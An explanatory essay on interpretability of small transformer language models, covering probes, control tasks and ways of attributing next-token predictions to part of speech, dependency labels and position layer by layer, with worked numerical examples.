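# Attributing a small language model's predictions to part of speech, dependency and position, layer by layer

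## The model, the linguistic categories and three meanings of attribution

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. It represents the words so far as long lists of numbers. From these lists, researchers can recover much of the grammar, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb and whether it is the subject or object of its sentence, as well as roughly where the word stands in the text. Attribution tries to establish how such information relates to the model's predictions. It is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Much of the detailed work uses very small models because researchers can take them apart and retrain them from scratch.

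The word "attribution" covers several different measurements that are easily confused. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained a four-layer model on children's stories and reported figures for parts of speech, grammatical relations and position. These figures measure how strongly one part of the training signal pushed the model towards representing a feature, not how much of a prediction is due to grammar or position. Understanding the difference requires some knowledge of how the model computes and what the labels mean.

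### One sentence through the model

The story model is a transformer, the standard design for language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates a transformer's input with the sentence "Janet will back the bill", which is short enough to follow all the way through.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. We assume here that each word is one token. Each token has its own row in a table, and that row, called the token's embedding, is the vector the computation starts with. In the story model, a vector has 128 numbers. The simplest way to handle word order is to add a second learned vector for the token's position, so "the" enters the first layer as the vector for "the" plus the vector for "fourth position".

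Four layers follow, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention is the only operation that moves information from one token position to another. An attention head turns the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at positions up to $i$, and mixes the corresponding values according to how well they match:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

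Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The condition $j \le i$ makes the transformer causal. At "the", a head can draw on "Janet", "will", "back" and "the" itself, but not on "bill". Without that restriction, training would be pointless because the answer would already be in the input. The feed-forward step then works on each position separately. In the story model, it expands the 128 numbers to 512, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result to 128 again. Its weights differ from layer to layer but are the same at every position.

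Both steps add their output to the vector already there, which is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. After four layers, the vector at "the" is therefore the sum of nine terms: the starting embedding, four attention outputs and four feed-forward outputs.

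To get a prediction, the model rescales this final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per candidate next token, its logit. Softmax turns the logits $u$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

If the training text continues with "bill", the loss at "the" is $-\log p(\text{bill})$. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of about 0.36, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the average loss. Each position has its own loss, so the sentence trains the model to predict "will" after "Janet" and "bill" after "the" at the same time.

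The vector at a position thus starts as a description of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. Jurafsky and Martin note that the early layers mostly represent the current token and the highest layers usually represent the next. Linguistic labels describe the current token, so what a researcher finds when looking for them depends on the layer.

### Three kinds of label, two of them nearly the same

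The table gives the usual grammatical analysis of the sentence. The values in the last column would apply if the sentence occupied tokens 101 to 105 of a 201-token story.

| Word | Part of speech | Dependency label | Place in the input | Place in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janet | proper noun | nsubj (subject of "back") | 1 | 0.500 |
| will | auxiliary | aux (auxiliary of "back") | 2 | 0.505 |
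| back | verb | root (main word of the sentence) | 3 | 0.510 |
| the | determiner | det (determiner of "bill") | 4 | 0.515 |
| bill | noun | obj (object of "back") | 5 | 0.520 |

A part-of-speech tag names the class of a word. A dependency label names the relation between a word and its head, the word it depends on. In a dependency analysis, every word except the root has exactly one head (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). The most widely used set of labels comes from Universal Dependencies, an open project that uses 37 relations to annotate grammar in more than a hundred languages.

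The two position columns pose different problems for the model. The position vector gives the model a token's place in the input, but the model has to infer the token's place in the story from the content. Rofin and colleagues cut 64-token pieces out of the stories at random points, so the fourth token of a piece may come from a story's opening or from its last line. An opening can be easy to recognize. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found "once upon a time" in 59% of the texts in TinyStories, the collection of machine-written children's stories on whose second version Rofin and colleagues trained. The clues are much weaker in the middle of a story.

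Part of speech and dependency, on the other hand, overlap heavily. Universal Dependencies' *det* page gives the guideline that a word with the tag DET (determiner) most commonly has the relation det, and vice versa. On the *det* page for English, 19,091 words have the label det, and the five most frequent pairings alone include 19,021 of them (99.6%) with the tag DET. Universal Dependencies' *DET* page gives 19,648 English words with that tag, so if both counts come from the same release, at least 96.8% of determiners have the label det. The exceptions are words like "my", which some datasets tag as a determiner but label as a possessive modifier.

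Looking for "determiner" in a model's vectors and then for "det" is therefore looking for almost the same thing twice, and it would make little sense to credit separate amounts to part of speech and dependency and then add them. Other categories overlap less. A noun, for example, can be a subject, an object or several other things, so its dependency label adds information that its part of speech doesn't give.

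### What a tagger can use and the model cannot

The labels come from a tagger or parser, which works under easier conditions than the causal model because it can use the words that follow, and the model cannot. In teaching slides from Stanford University (2021), tagging is a map from a whole sequence of words to a whole sequence of tags.

For many words this makes no difference. Between 80% and 86% of the distinct words in two standard English corpora have only one possible tag, according to a textbook passage in slides from UMass Amherst. But that figure counts each distinct word once, and some very common words have more than one tag. "That" is a determiner in "Does that flight serve dinner" and introduces a clause in "I thought that your flight was earlier". "This" appears 894 times as a determiner and 508 times as a pronoun in the English counts from Universal Dependencies. If a text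 opens with "This", the odds between those two uses are about 64 to 36 from the word alone, and no amount of training will let the model improve on them until it sees the next token.

The lack of later context affects dependency labels more than part-of-speech tags. At "Janet" the tag is settled, but the label is not, because the sentence could have continued as "Janet's dog barked", where "Janet" is not the subject. Even "bill" could turn out to be a modifier, as in "Janet will back the bill amendment". Jurafsky and Martin trace a parser through "Book me the morning flight". The parser sets "morning" aside, then attaches it to "flight" after reading that word. In a causal transformer, the vector at "morning" cannot include information from later words, although the vector at "flight" can use information from "morning" through attention.

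At best, then, the vector at an ambiguous word can represent a guess, or several guesses at once. In another example from Jurafsky and Martin, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector at "it" might well have aspects of both the chicken and the road. When a method recovers a dependency label poorly from a model's vectors, part of the reason may be that the information needed to determine the label was not available to the model.

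### Feature directions

To measure what a label does, a researcher first has to find it among the 128 numbers. The usual assumption is that it lies along a direction. Rofin and colleagues define a feature as the inner product

$$f = \langle w, r_i^k \rangle$$

where $r_i^k$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $k$ and $w$ is the feature direction, a vector of the same length. One multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. If $w$ is a good direction for "determiner", $f$ will be high at "the" and low at "back". The direction usually comes from a probe, a simple model that predicts the label from the vectors. Rofin and colleagues fit a separate probe for each layer and position, so "the determiner direction" is really a family of directions, and one that works after layer 1 may not work after layer 3.

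The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis. Seminar slides from Imperial College London (2026) present it as the core assumption of this style of interpretability. The slides also place linear probes at the level of association, because a probe can show that the vectors are associated with the label but not that later layers use that information. Rofin and colleagues also acknowledge that learned representations are not always linear.

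### Contribution, dependence and influence

When "bill" follows "the", we can ask how much of the logit for "bill" comes from the determiner feature at "the". If $w$ has length one, the residual vector after the last layer is the sum of $f w$ and a remainder. Ignoring the final rescaling, the part of the logit that comes from the feature, called the feature's contribution, is $f \langle w, u_{\text{bill}} \rangle$, where $u_{\text{bill}}$ is the unembedding vector for "bill". The example below uses invented numbers for a three-word vocabulary to show how the contribution behaves.

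| Next token | Logit | Contribution of the feature | Probability | Logit without the feature | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bill | 3 | +2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.42 |
| law | 2 | +2 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.16 |
| ran | 0 | −1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.42 |

The feature supplies two thirds of the logit for "bill", but removing it lowers the probability of "bill" by only about 41%, from 0.71 to 0.42. This drop is the prediction's dependence on the feature, and it can change even when the contribution stays the same. If the feature had added 2 to all three logits, its contribution to "bill" would still be 2, but removing it would change none of the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

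Dependence is the causal meaning of attribution. The lecture slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025) call a component important if changing or removing it changes the model's behaviour. In their example, a model completes "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with "35" at a probability of 0.40, and multiplying one component's output by zero lowers that to 0.15. The result depends heavily on where the removal takes place. If the determiner feature is removed after layer 1, layer 2 may well recompute it, since the embedding of "the" is still in the residual stream. The measured dependence would then be small even if the prediction relies strongly on the feature in later layers.

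Influence describes which losses during training caused the model to represent "determiner" at this position. Rofin and colleagues fix one position and one layer and sort the training signal by the route it takes. Direct influence comes from the loss on the immediate next token, "bill", and passes through the vector at "the". Pre-cached influence comes from the loss on whatever follows "bill", which can also shape the vector at "the" because attention at "bill" can draw on it. The rest is shared influence, which takes routes that avoid this vector but still changes the weights that compute it, since the same weights are used at every position.

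Influence measures how far each part of the signal moved a feature's value towards its value in the finished model, summed over the whole of training. It is not in units of logits or probabilities. A feature can develop nearly entirely through direct influence and still contribute nothing to the prediction in a particular sentence. The reverse case prompted the study. Trained transformers contain features that don't help predict the immediate next token, and looking only at that token's prediction will not explain why they are there.

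### Two senses of "direct"

"Direct" has one meaning for a finished model and another for its training, and papers rarely explain the difference. For Elhage and colleagues, the direct path runs from a token's embedding to the unembedding without going through any layer. By extension, a component's direct effect is the part of its effect on the output that bypasses everything later in the network, and its indirect effect is the part that passes through later components. In training, influence is direct when the training signal comes from the loss on the immediate next token and goes through the vector in question, though the signal may also run through all the later layers.

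Suppose the determiner feature is present at "the" after layer 1, and the feed-forward step in layer 3 uses it to raise the logits of nouns. This effect is indirect in the trained model, but the training signal that flows back along the same route from the loss on "bill" counts as direct influence. Every pre-cached route, however, is also indirect in the layer-skipping sense, because information can get from "the" to a later position only through attention.

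After layer 4 no attention step remains, so the vector at "the" can affect only the prediction of "bill". Pre-cached influence is therefore zero there for every feature. If this influence falls towards the top of the network in a layer-by-layer plot, some of that fall is due to the architecture and would appear for any feature.

### What counts as small

Jurafsky and Martin estimate the number of parameters (trainable weights) in a transformer, excluding the embeddings, as 12 times the number of layers times the square of the vector length. For four layers and vectors of 128 numbers, the estimate is 786,432. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers, has about half a million times as many.

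Published parameter counts for small models can be misleading because they may leave out embeddings, which can make up most of the total. Finke and colleagues point out that TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters with embeddings included. Their own models have between 1.25 million and 35 million, counted the same way, and the smallest has the same number of layers, vector length and number of attention heads as the story model. Each can be trained within 12 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

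The question about influence can be answered because the models take little compute to train. Rofin and colleagues have to train each model twice, since the feature directions come from the finished model. The second run starts from the same initial weights and uses the same data in the same order, but this time the researchers compute the influences at every step. Saving all the necessary gradients during the first run would avoid the repetition but take an enormous amount of disk space. They used this two-run procedure for ten random starting points, and trained further models with part of the signal blocked.

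Nobody is going to do that routinely with a model of hundreds of billions of parameters. Contribution and dependence can still be measured at that scale, since both need only the finished model. For influence in Gemma 2, a larger model from Google, Rofin and colleagues could only estimate the ratio between pre-cached and direct influence near the end of training, because they had no access to the earlier stages.

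## Reading linguistic information from each layer

The simplest thing to measure in a finished model is whether a label can be recovered from its vectors. This takes no retraining, and the field is old and active. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in language models, covers 147 studies that use probes. The scores in such studies measure how readable a label is at a given layer, not contributions, dependences or influences.

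### Training a probe

To measure how well part of speech can be read after layer 2, a researcher can run a few thousand tagged sentences through the model without changing its weights and save the layer-2 vector at every word. If the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, she has to choose a vector to represent the whole word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) uses the vector of the last piece.

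The vectors become the rows of a matrix $X$. The tags become the rows of a matrix $Y$, with a 1 in the column of the correct tag and 0 elsewhere. Ridge regression, which Li and Subramani use for their linear probes, gives the probe's weights in one step:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Each column of $W$ is the feature direction for one tag. To tag a new word, the probe multiplies the word's vector by $W$ and picks the tag with the highest score. Accuracy is the share of words it tags correctly in sentences not used for fitting. Repeating this for every layer gives a layer profile.

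For numerical labels, such as position, the score is instead $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the mean gets 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new data.

For dependencies, many studies look for the whole tree instead of a label at each word. To build a structural probe, researchers fit a linear map so that the squared distance between two mapped word vectors approximates the number of links between the words in the tree. In "Janet will back the bill", "the" should be at a squared distance of 1 from "bill", 2 from "back" and 3 from "Janet". They then join the words into the tree with the smallest total distance and score the probe by the share of true links it recovers.

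### Control tasks

A part-of-speech probe can score well without detecting any grammatical information. Most words have only one possible tag, so a probe that can identify the word "the" can memorize that its tag is "determiner".

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that is now standard. For their part-of-speech control task, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For dependencies, their control task attached each distinct word at random to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

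The vectors tested came from ELMo, a language model older than the transformers discussed here. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so nearly all of its success could have come from memorizing. On dependencies, that type of probe did better on the random task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

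The control also reversed a comparison between layers, so which layer appears to hold more part-of-speech information depends on whether the probe is scored by accuracy or selectivity. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy, slightly lower than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses word identity as a shortcut, and that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

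Selectivity also has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% accuracy on random tags for a prompting-based probe that looked highly selective by other tests. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. I think this doubt is justified, because a random tag depends only on the word, and the model's vectors encode the word. Control accuracy therefore partly measures how easily word identity can be read from a layer.

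The scores also don't allow comparisons between categories. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Decodability* that the tasks have different labels and difficulties, and that a high score shows that information is available, not how much it shapes the vectors. In a regression on 1,577 accuracy scores, *The Grammar of Transformers* associates part of speech and other lexical properties with scores 0.12 higher, and hierarchical structure with scores 0.06 lower, but this doesn't show that models rely more on part of speech.

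Their alternative reverses the probe by predicting the model's vectors from a set of known features. They then remove one group of features, refit, and measure how much the error grows. In BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, syntactic and lexical features each contributed something the other did not. But their syntactic group combines part of speech, dependency label, tree depth and word position, so the result doesn't give a separate figure for each.

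### Grammar and word meaning by depth

Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's inflection (such as past tense or plural) and its lexeme (the dictionary word behind the form). Inflection is closely related to part of speech. In English, linear probes predicted inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at every depth, and selectivity across models and languages was 0.4 to 0.6. Lexeme accuracy began at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth, most steeply in encoders, which use context from both directions.

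Lexeme selectivity stayed near zero throughout, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that surface correlations drive the early accuracy. That interpretation may be too harsh, because their control task gives each word form a random label. A word form usually determines the lexeme too, so the real task and the control are almost the same.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that structural probes for dependency trees typically score best in the middle layers, and that for most models the best layer is in the first half. An average over all relations hides differences between them. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored each relation separately in BERT, GPT-2, GPT-J and two other models. Passive auxiliaries scored near the top and adverbial clauses near the bottom, although the two are about equally common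 in the corpus.

The distance between a word and its head explains much of the difference. Recovery drops steeply over the first few words of distance, then levels off. It is also worse for relations whose heads are more varied. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that distance and depth in the tree best predict whether a probe finds a link. A poor score for a relation may therefore reflect the position of its words as much as the relation itself.

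In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) studied 58 properties of words, most of them from human ratings or experiments, in five encoders and five decoders (causal models like the story model). Frequency was most readable in early layers, while concreteness and emotional tone peaked in later ones. No property in any model had its highest selectivity in the final layer. In decoders, only 0.86% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the model.

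For encoders, the choice of score mattered a great deal. The last fifth of layers contained 7.41% of the best layers by selectivity but 29.66% by raw $R^2$. Selectivity here differs somewhat from Hewitt and Liang's measure, because Tikhomirova and Wulff shuffled the ratings and tested on words the probe had not seen, so memorization could not help. The control scores ran from −0.58 to −0.01, so subtracting them raised selectivity, and raised it more for layers where the probe overfit badly to the shuffled ratings.

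### The shape of the vectors

Other researchers study how the vectors are arranged. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared about 2,000 pairs of short sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They tested whether sentences that are close neighbours in the model have partners that are also close neighbours, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the nearest neighbours match).

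In DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, this similarity was above 0.7 at every layer when the vectors of the last six tokens were concatenated. Averaging over tokens, which discards word order, lowered the similarity, but it stayed above 0.4. Paraphrases, which share meaning but not form, had low similarity in the early layers and high similarity in the central ones.

They also averaged the vectors of sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence, giving a "syntactic centroid" $S$, and removed that direction from a sentence vector $X$:

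$$X' = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{|S|^2} S$$

At the best layer, removing a sequence's centroid lowered a linear classifier's accuracy for that sequence from 0.85 to 0.10. Removing the centroid of a different sequence lowered it only to 0.81, and removing a centroid for meaning, averaged over translations, had no effect. So this kind of syntax lies largely along directions in activation space. However, the test measured the effect on the classifier's accuracy, not on the model's predictions.

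Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained a linear map to split each vector into a syntactic block, a semantic block and a remainder. The syntactic block had to group sentences with the same grammatical template, and the semantic block had to group paraphrases. They then measured how much better each block was than the other at retrieving its own kind of match, as a fraction of its own accuracy. This advantage was 0.94 for syntax and 0.66 for meaning with a general invertible map, compared with 0.33 and 0.16 when the map could only regroup individual neurons. The table's caption attributes these results to Pythia 410M, but the text attributes them to GPT-2 XL. They report that the separation holds across all layers in the models they tested, which include two small Pythia models.

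Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, used the lengths of vectors as well as their directions. They call a token a repelling magnet if the vectors that point the same way tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. In the early layers of BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama, function words such as "the" and "was" were usually repelling. The correlation between magnet strength and the split into function and content words reached 0.8, then declined with depth. The method uses no probe, but the split is coarse, and function words are also very frequent, so frequency may partly explain the correlation.

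In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) estimated the local dimension around a text's vector, which is the number of independent directions in which nearby vectors vary. They represented each excerpt by the vector at its last token and compared it with its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 others. Then they predicted the local dimension from 46 features of the text, including the proportions of parts of speech and dependency labels. The table gives the $R^2$ of those predictions.

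| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.256 | 0.505 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.246 | 0.547 | 0.432 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.270 | 0.439 | 0.311 |

In all three models, the most useful feature in the early layer was the number of tokens. In the middle layer, the most useful feature was the proportion of common nouns in Pythia and Apertus, and average token length in Qwen. These results measure how well grammar predicts the geometry around a text, not how accurately a noun or a subject can be read from a vector.

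### How models represent position

The importance of token count in early layers partly reflects position, since an excerpt's length is roughly the position of its last token. In models with position vectors, those vectors provide this position directly, but the model has to compute other kinds of position.

*Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, an informal write-up on researcher Neel Nanda's website, describes one such test. The input to GPT-2 Small was a fixed opening followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A probe after layer 3 often identified which of the seven words a token belonged to, even among tokens at the same position in the input, though it did worse on later words. According to the write-up, the probe may have been helped by other cues, since word number was correlated with input position, and a word's final token begins with a space only if the word is a single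 token.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give a much more detailed account for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it prose wrapped at a fixed width of between 15 and 150 characters. The input doesn't include the width or any character counts, so to predict the next line break, the model has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains, estimate the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit.

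A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the count lies along a curve in the residual stream rather than a straight line. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. They also found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, and together trace the curve.

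They explain the curve in a few dimensions as a compromise. A single dimension would not keep neighbouring counts distinct enough, and a separate dimension for every count would use too much of the vector. Attention heads can also use the curve. Some heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for line width at a certain offset, and the match is strong when the line is nearly full.

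Gurnee and colleagues then checked that the model uses this representation. Removing the subspace from an early layer greatly affected the loss only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they subtracted the average vector for the original count and added the average for another. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

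When a study gives position a single feature direction, as with the story model's scale from 0 to 1, a good linear fit doesn't show that the model represents position along a line. Removing that direction could leave much of the information about position in place.

### Why the profiles disagree

| Study | Models | Label | Measure | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani | 25, including GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen | Inflection | Linear probe accuracy | Flat |
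| *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* | Several, including GPT-2 | Dependency tree | Links recovered | Usually peaks in the middle or first half |
| Tikhomirova and Wulff | 5 encoders, 5 decoders | Word properties | $R^2$ minus control | Frequency early, emotion later |
| Acevedo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Part-of-speech sequence; meaning | Neighbour similarity | Syntax high throughout, meaning highest in the centre |
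| Saha and colleagues | Pythia, GPT-2 XL | Grammatical template; meaning | Retrieval after a trained map | Separation at all layers |
| Liu and colleagues | BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma, Llama | Function or content word | Correlation with magnet strength | High early, then declines |
| Domenichelli and colleagues | Pythia, Qwen, Apertus | 46 text features | Prediction of local dimension | Peaks in the middle |

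Differences between models can't be the main reason the layer profiles disagree. Li and Subramani studied Qwen2.5-7B and versions of Pythia-6.9B, as did Domenichelli and colleagues, yet one profile is flat and the other has a clear peak. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's data, information is spread broadly across the layers of RoBERTa-Large and concentrated in the middle layers of Qwen3-32B. But changing how they extracted the word vectors, for example by using real sentences instead of isolated words, had effects of similar size.

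Labels explain part of it. With the same models and the same probe, inflection stays readable while the lexeme fades.

The choice of measure probably explains most of the remaining differences. A trained probe can detect a weak direction as well as a strong one if the direction is consistent, so its results may stay flat across layers even if the information takes up less and less of the vector. Neighbour similarity and local dimension depend on whatever dominates the vectors. If this explanation is right, grammar can be readable at almost every layer but prominent only at some. It remains an interpretation, because nobody has tested it by running all these measures on one model with one set of labels.

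Different measures can lead to different conclusions, even within one study. When Acevedo and colleagues removed the syntactic centroid, paraphrases became less similar by their neighbour measure, but the share of correct paraphrases among the three closest candidates rose from 0.85 to 0.90 at the best layer.

The transformers in the table all have at least 12 layers, so "the middle third" and "early" have no obvious equivalent in a model with four.

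### Readable does not mean used

The embedding of "the" can persist in the residual stream, so a probe after layer 3 could identify the word as a determiner even if no layer used that information. Some of Li and Subramani's results are consistent with this. In the middle layers, probes identified the lexeme with an accuracy of about 0.6 to 0.9 from the residual stream, but only 0.2 to 0.4 from the outputs of attention heads. When probe accuracy stays flat across layers, it may largely show that information already in the residual stream has not been erased.

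A low score is equally hard to interpret because, as Tikhomirova and Wulff point out, the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* also found that syntax probe scores mostly did not predict how well models did on tests of syntax.

Changing the vectors is informative only if the researcher then measures the effect on the model's behaviour. Li and Subramani shifted a word's vector from past tense towards an "-ing" form, but they judged success by their own probe. Liu and colleagues deleted the repelling magnets after layer 1 of BERT, and tagging accuracy fell to 6.8%, compared with 74.0% when they deleted the same number of random tokens. However, they had first retrained the model as a tagger. Of these studies, only the one on line breaks changed the information inside a model and measured the effect on its next-token predictions.

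## Splitting the output into contributions that add up

Unlike probe scores, contributions are parts of the model's output. Researchers can split a logit among layers, input words or directions such as "determiner". The shares must add up to the logit, but many different splits meet that requirement.

### The logit as a sum of writes

Let $x_0$ be the starting embedding at one position, and let $a_l$ and $m_l$ be the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps in layer $l$. The final vector is their sum. Its inner product with $u_w$, the unembedding vector for the word $w$, is therefore also a sum:

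$$\mathrm{logit}_w = \langle x_0, u_w \rangle + \sum_{l} \langle a_l, u_w \rangle + \sum_{l} \langle m_l, u_w \rangle$$

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) derives the split this way. Reading the terms individually is called direct logit attribution. Each term is a direct effect, so it leaves out what later layers do with the same write.

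Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the model has two layers. The unembedding vector is (1, 2) for "bill" and (2, 0) for a rival word, "law".

| Source | Write | Contribution to "bill" | Contribution to "law" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Layer 1 | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Layer 2 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Total | (1, 1.5) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

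Layer 1 contributes five times as much to "bill" as layer 2, but both layers add the same amount to its lead over "law", because layer 2 also lowers the score of "law". The difference in the last column is therefore usually the better guide to the prediction. Ferrando and colleagues use such differences to explain why a model prefers "has" to "have".

The running total for "bill" is 1 after the embedding, 3.5 after layer 1 and 4 after layer 2. Applying the unembedding to an intermediate vector in this way is called the logit lens. If we ignore normalisation, a layer's contribution is the change in the logit-lens reading across that layer.

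### What normalisation does to the sum

Real models normalise the final vector before the unembedding. Layer normalisation computes

$$N(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{s(x)} \odot c + b$$

where $m(x)$ and $s(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $c$ and $b$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Subtracting the mean causes no difficulty, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The division does, because $s(x)$ depends on all the writes together.

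The usual solution is to compute $s(x)$ once, from the complete vector, and divide every part by that number. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) applies this rule at every normalisation step and collects the learned vector $b$ in a separate bias term, so the parts add up exactly.

The contributions add up at the scale of the full vector, but removing one of them changes that scale. Some models use RMSNorm, a simpler version that divides by the root mean square of the entries and doesn't subtract the mean. For (1, 1.5) the root mean square is about 1.27, so the contributions to "bill" shrink to 0.78, 1.96 and 0.39, a total of 3.14. If the scale stayed fixed, removing layer 1's write would lower the logit by 1.96. But the remaining vector is (0.5, 0.5), whose root mean square is only 0.5, so the logit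 drops by just 0.14, to 3.00.

Contribution and dependence can thus differ enormously even when no layer follows that could compensate for the removal.

### Sharing credit between overlapping categories

Each layer adds a separate vector, so the final vector is already a sum of contributions from the layers. Part of speech and dependency don't have separate vectors, so to give each a share, a researcher has to split the final vector along feature directions, which usually overlap.

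The final vector in the example, without normalisation, is (1, 1.5). Let the part-of-speech direction be (1, 0) and the dependency direction be (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length one, and their inner product is 0.6. It would be 0 if they were at right angles.

The obvious method, projecting the vector onto each direction separately, counts the overlap between the directions twice. The part-of-speech feature has the value 1, and the dot product of its direction with the unembedding vector for "bill" is 1, so its contribution is 1 × 1 = 1. The dependency feature has the value 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.8, and the dot product of its direction with the same unembedding vector is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so its contribution is 1.8 × 2.2 = 3.96. The two contributions add up to 4.96, but the logit is 4.

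A joint fit avoids the double counting. It looks for the amounts of the two directions that together rebuild the vector:

$$-0.125\,(1, 0) + 1.875\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1, 1.5)$$

The contributions are now −0.125 and 4.125. They sum to 4, but part of speech appears to count slightly against "bill".

Another option is to remove the categories one after the other. If part of speech is removed first, it gets 1, and the remainder, (0, 1.5), gives dependency 3. If dependency is removed first, it gets 3.96, which leaves 0.04 for part of speech. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages each category's contribution over all possible orders.

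| Rule | Part of speech | Dependency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate projections | 1 | 3.96 | 4.96 |
| Joint fit | −0.125 | 4.125 | 4 |
| Part of speech first | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Dependency first | 0.04 | 3.96 | 4 |
| Shapley average | 0.52 | 3.48 | 4 |

Every row describes the same vector, directions and output. When categories overlap, there is more than one way to divide the output among them, so a figure for one category means little without the rule used to calculate it.

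The Shapley average is attractive because neither category gains from going first, but it depends on which categories are included. If a researcher includes two dependency probes with the same direction, part of speech goes first in only a third of the orders, and its share falls from 0.52 to 0.36, although the model hasn't changed. This could easily happen by accident with labels as close as "determiner" and "det".

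Some figures don't depend on the rule for dividing the overlap. Part of speech contributes 1 alone and adds 0.04 once dependency is accounted for, and the two together contribute 4. Publishing all three would show how much of the credit depends on the rule. If the part-of-speech and dependency directions were at right angles, all the rules would agree. A vector of 128 numbers would also have a remainder that belongs to neither category, which the two-number example is too small to show.

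### Splitting by input token

Each input token starts with its own embedding, unlike a grammatical category, but attention mixes the tokens from the first layer on. Ferrando and colleagues first split each attention output by the position it came from, then estimate how much of each original token the vector at that position contains. In their illustration, two such vectors add 10 and 4 to a logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6.

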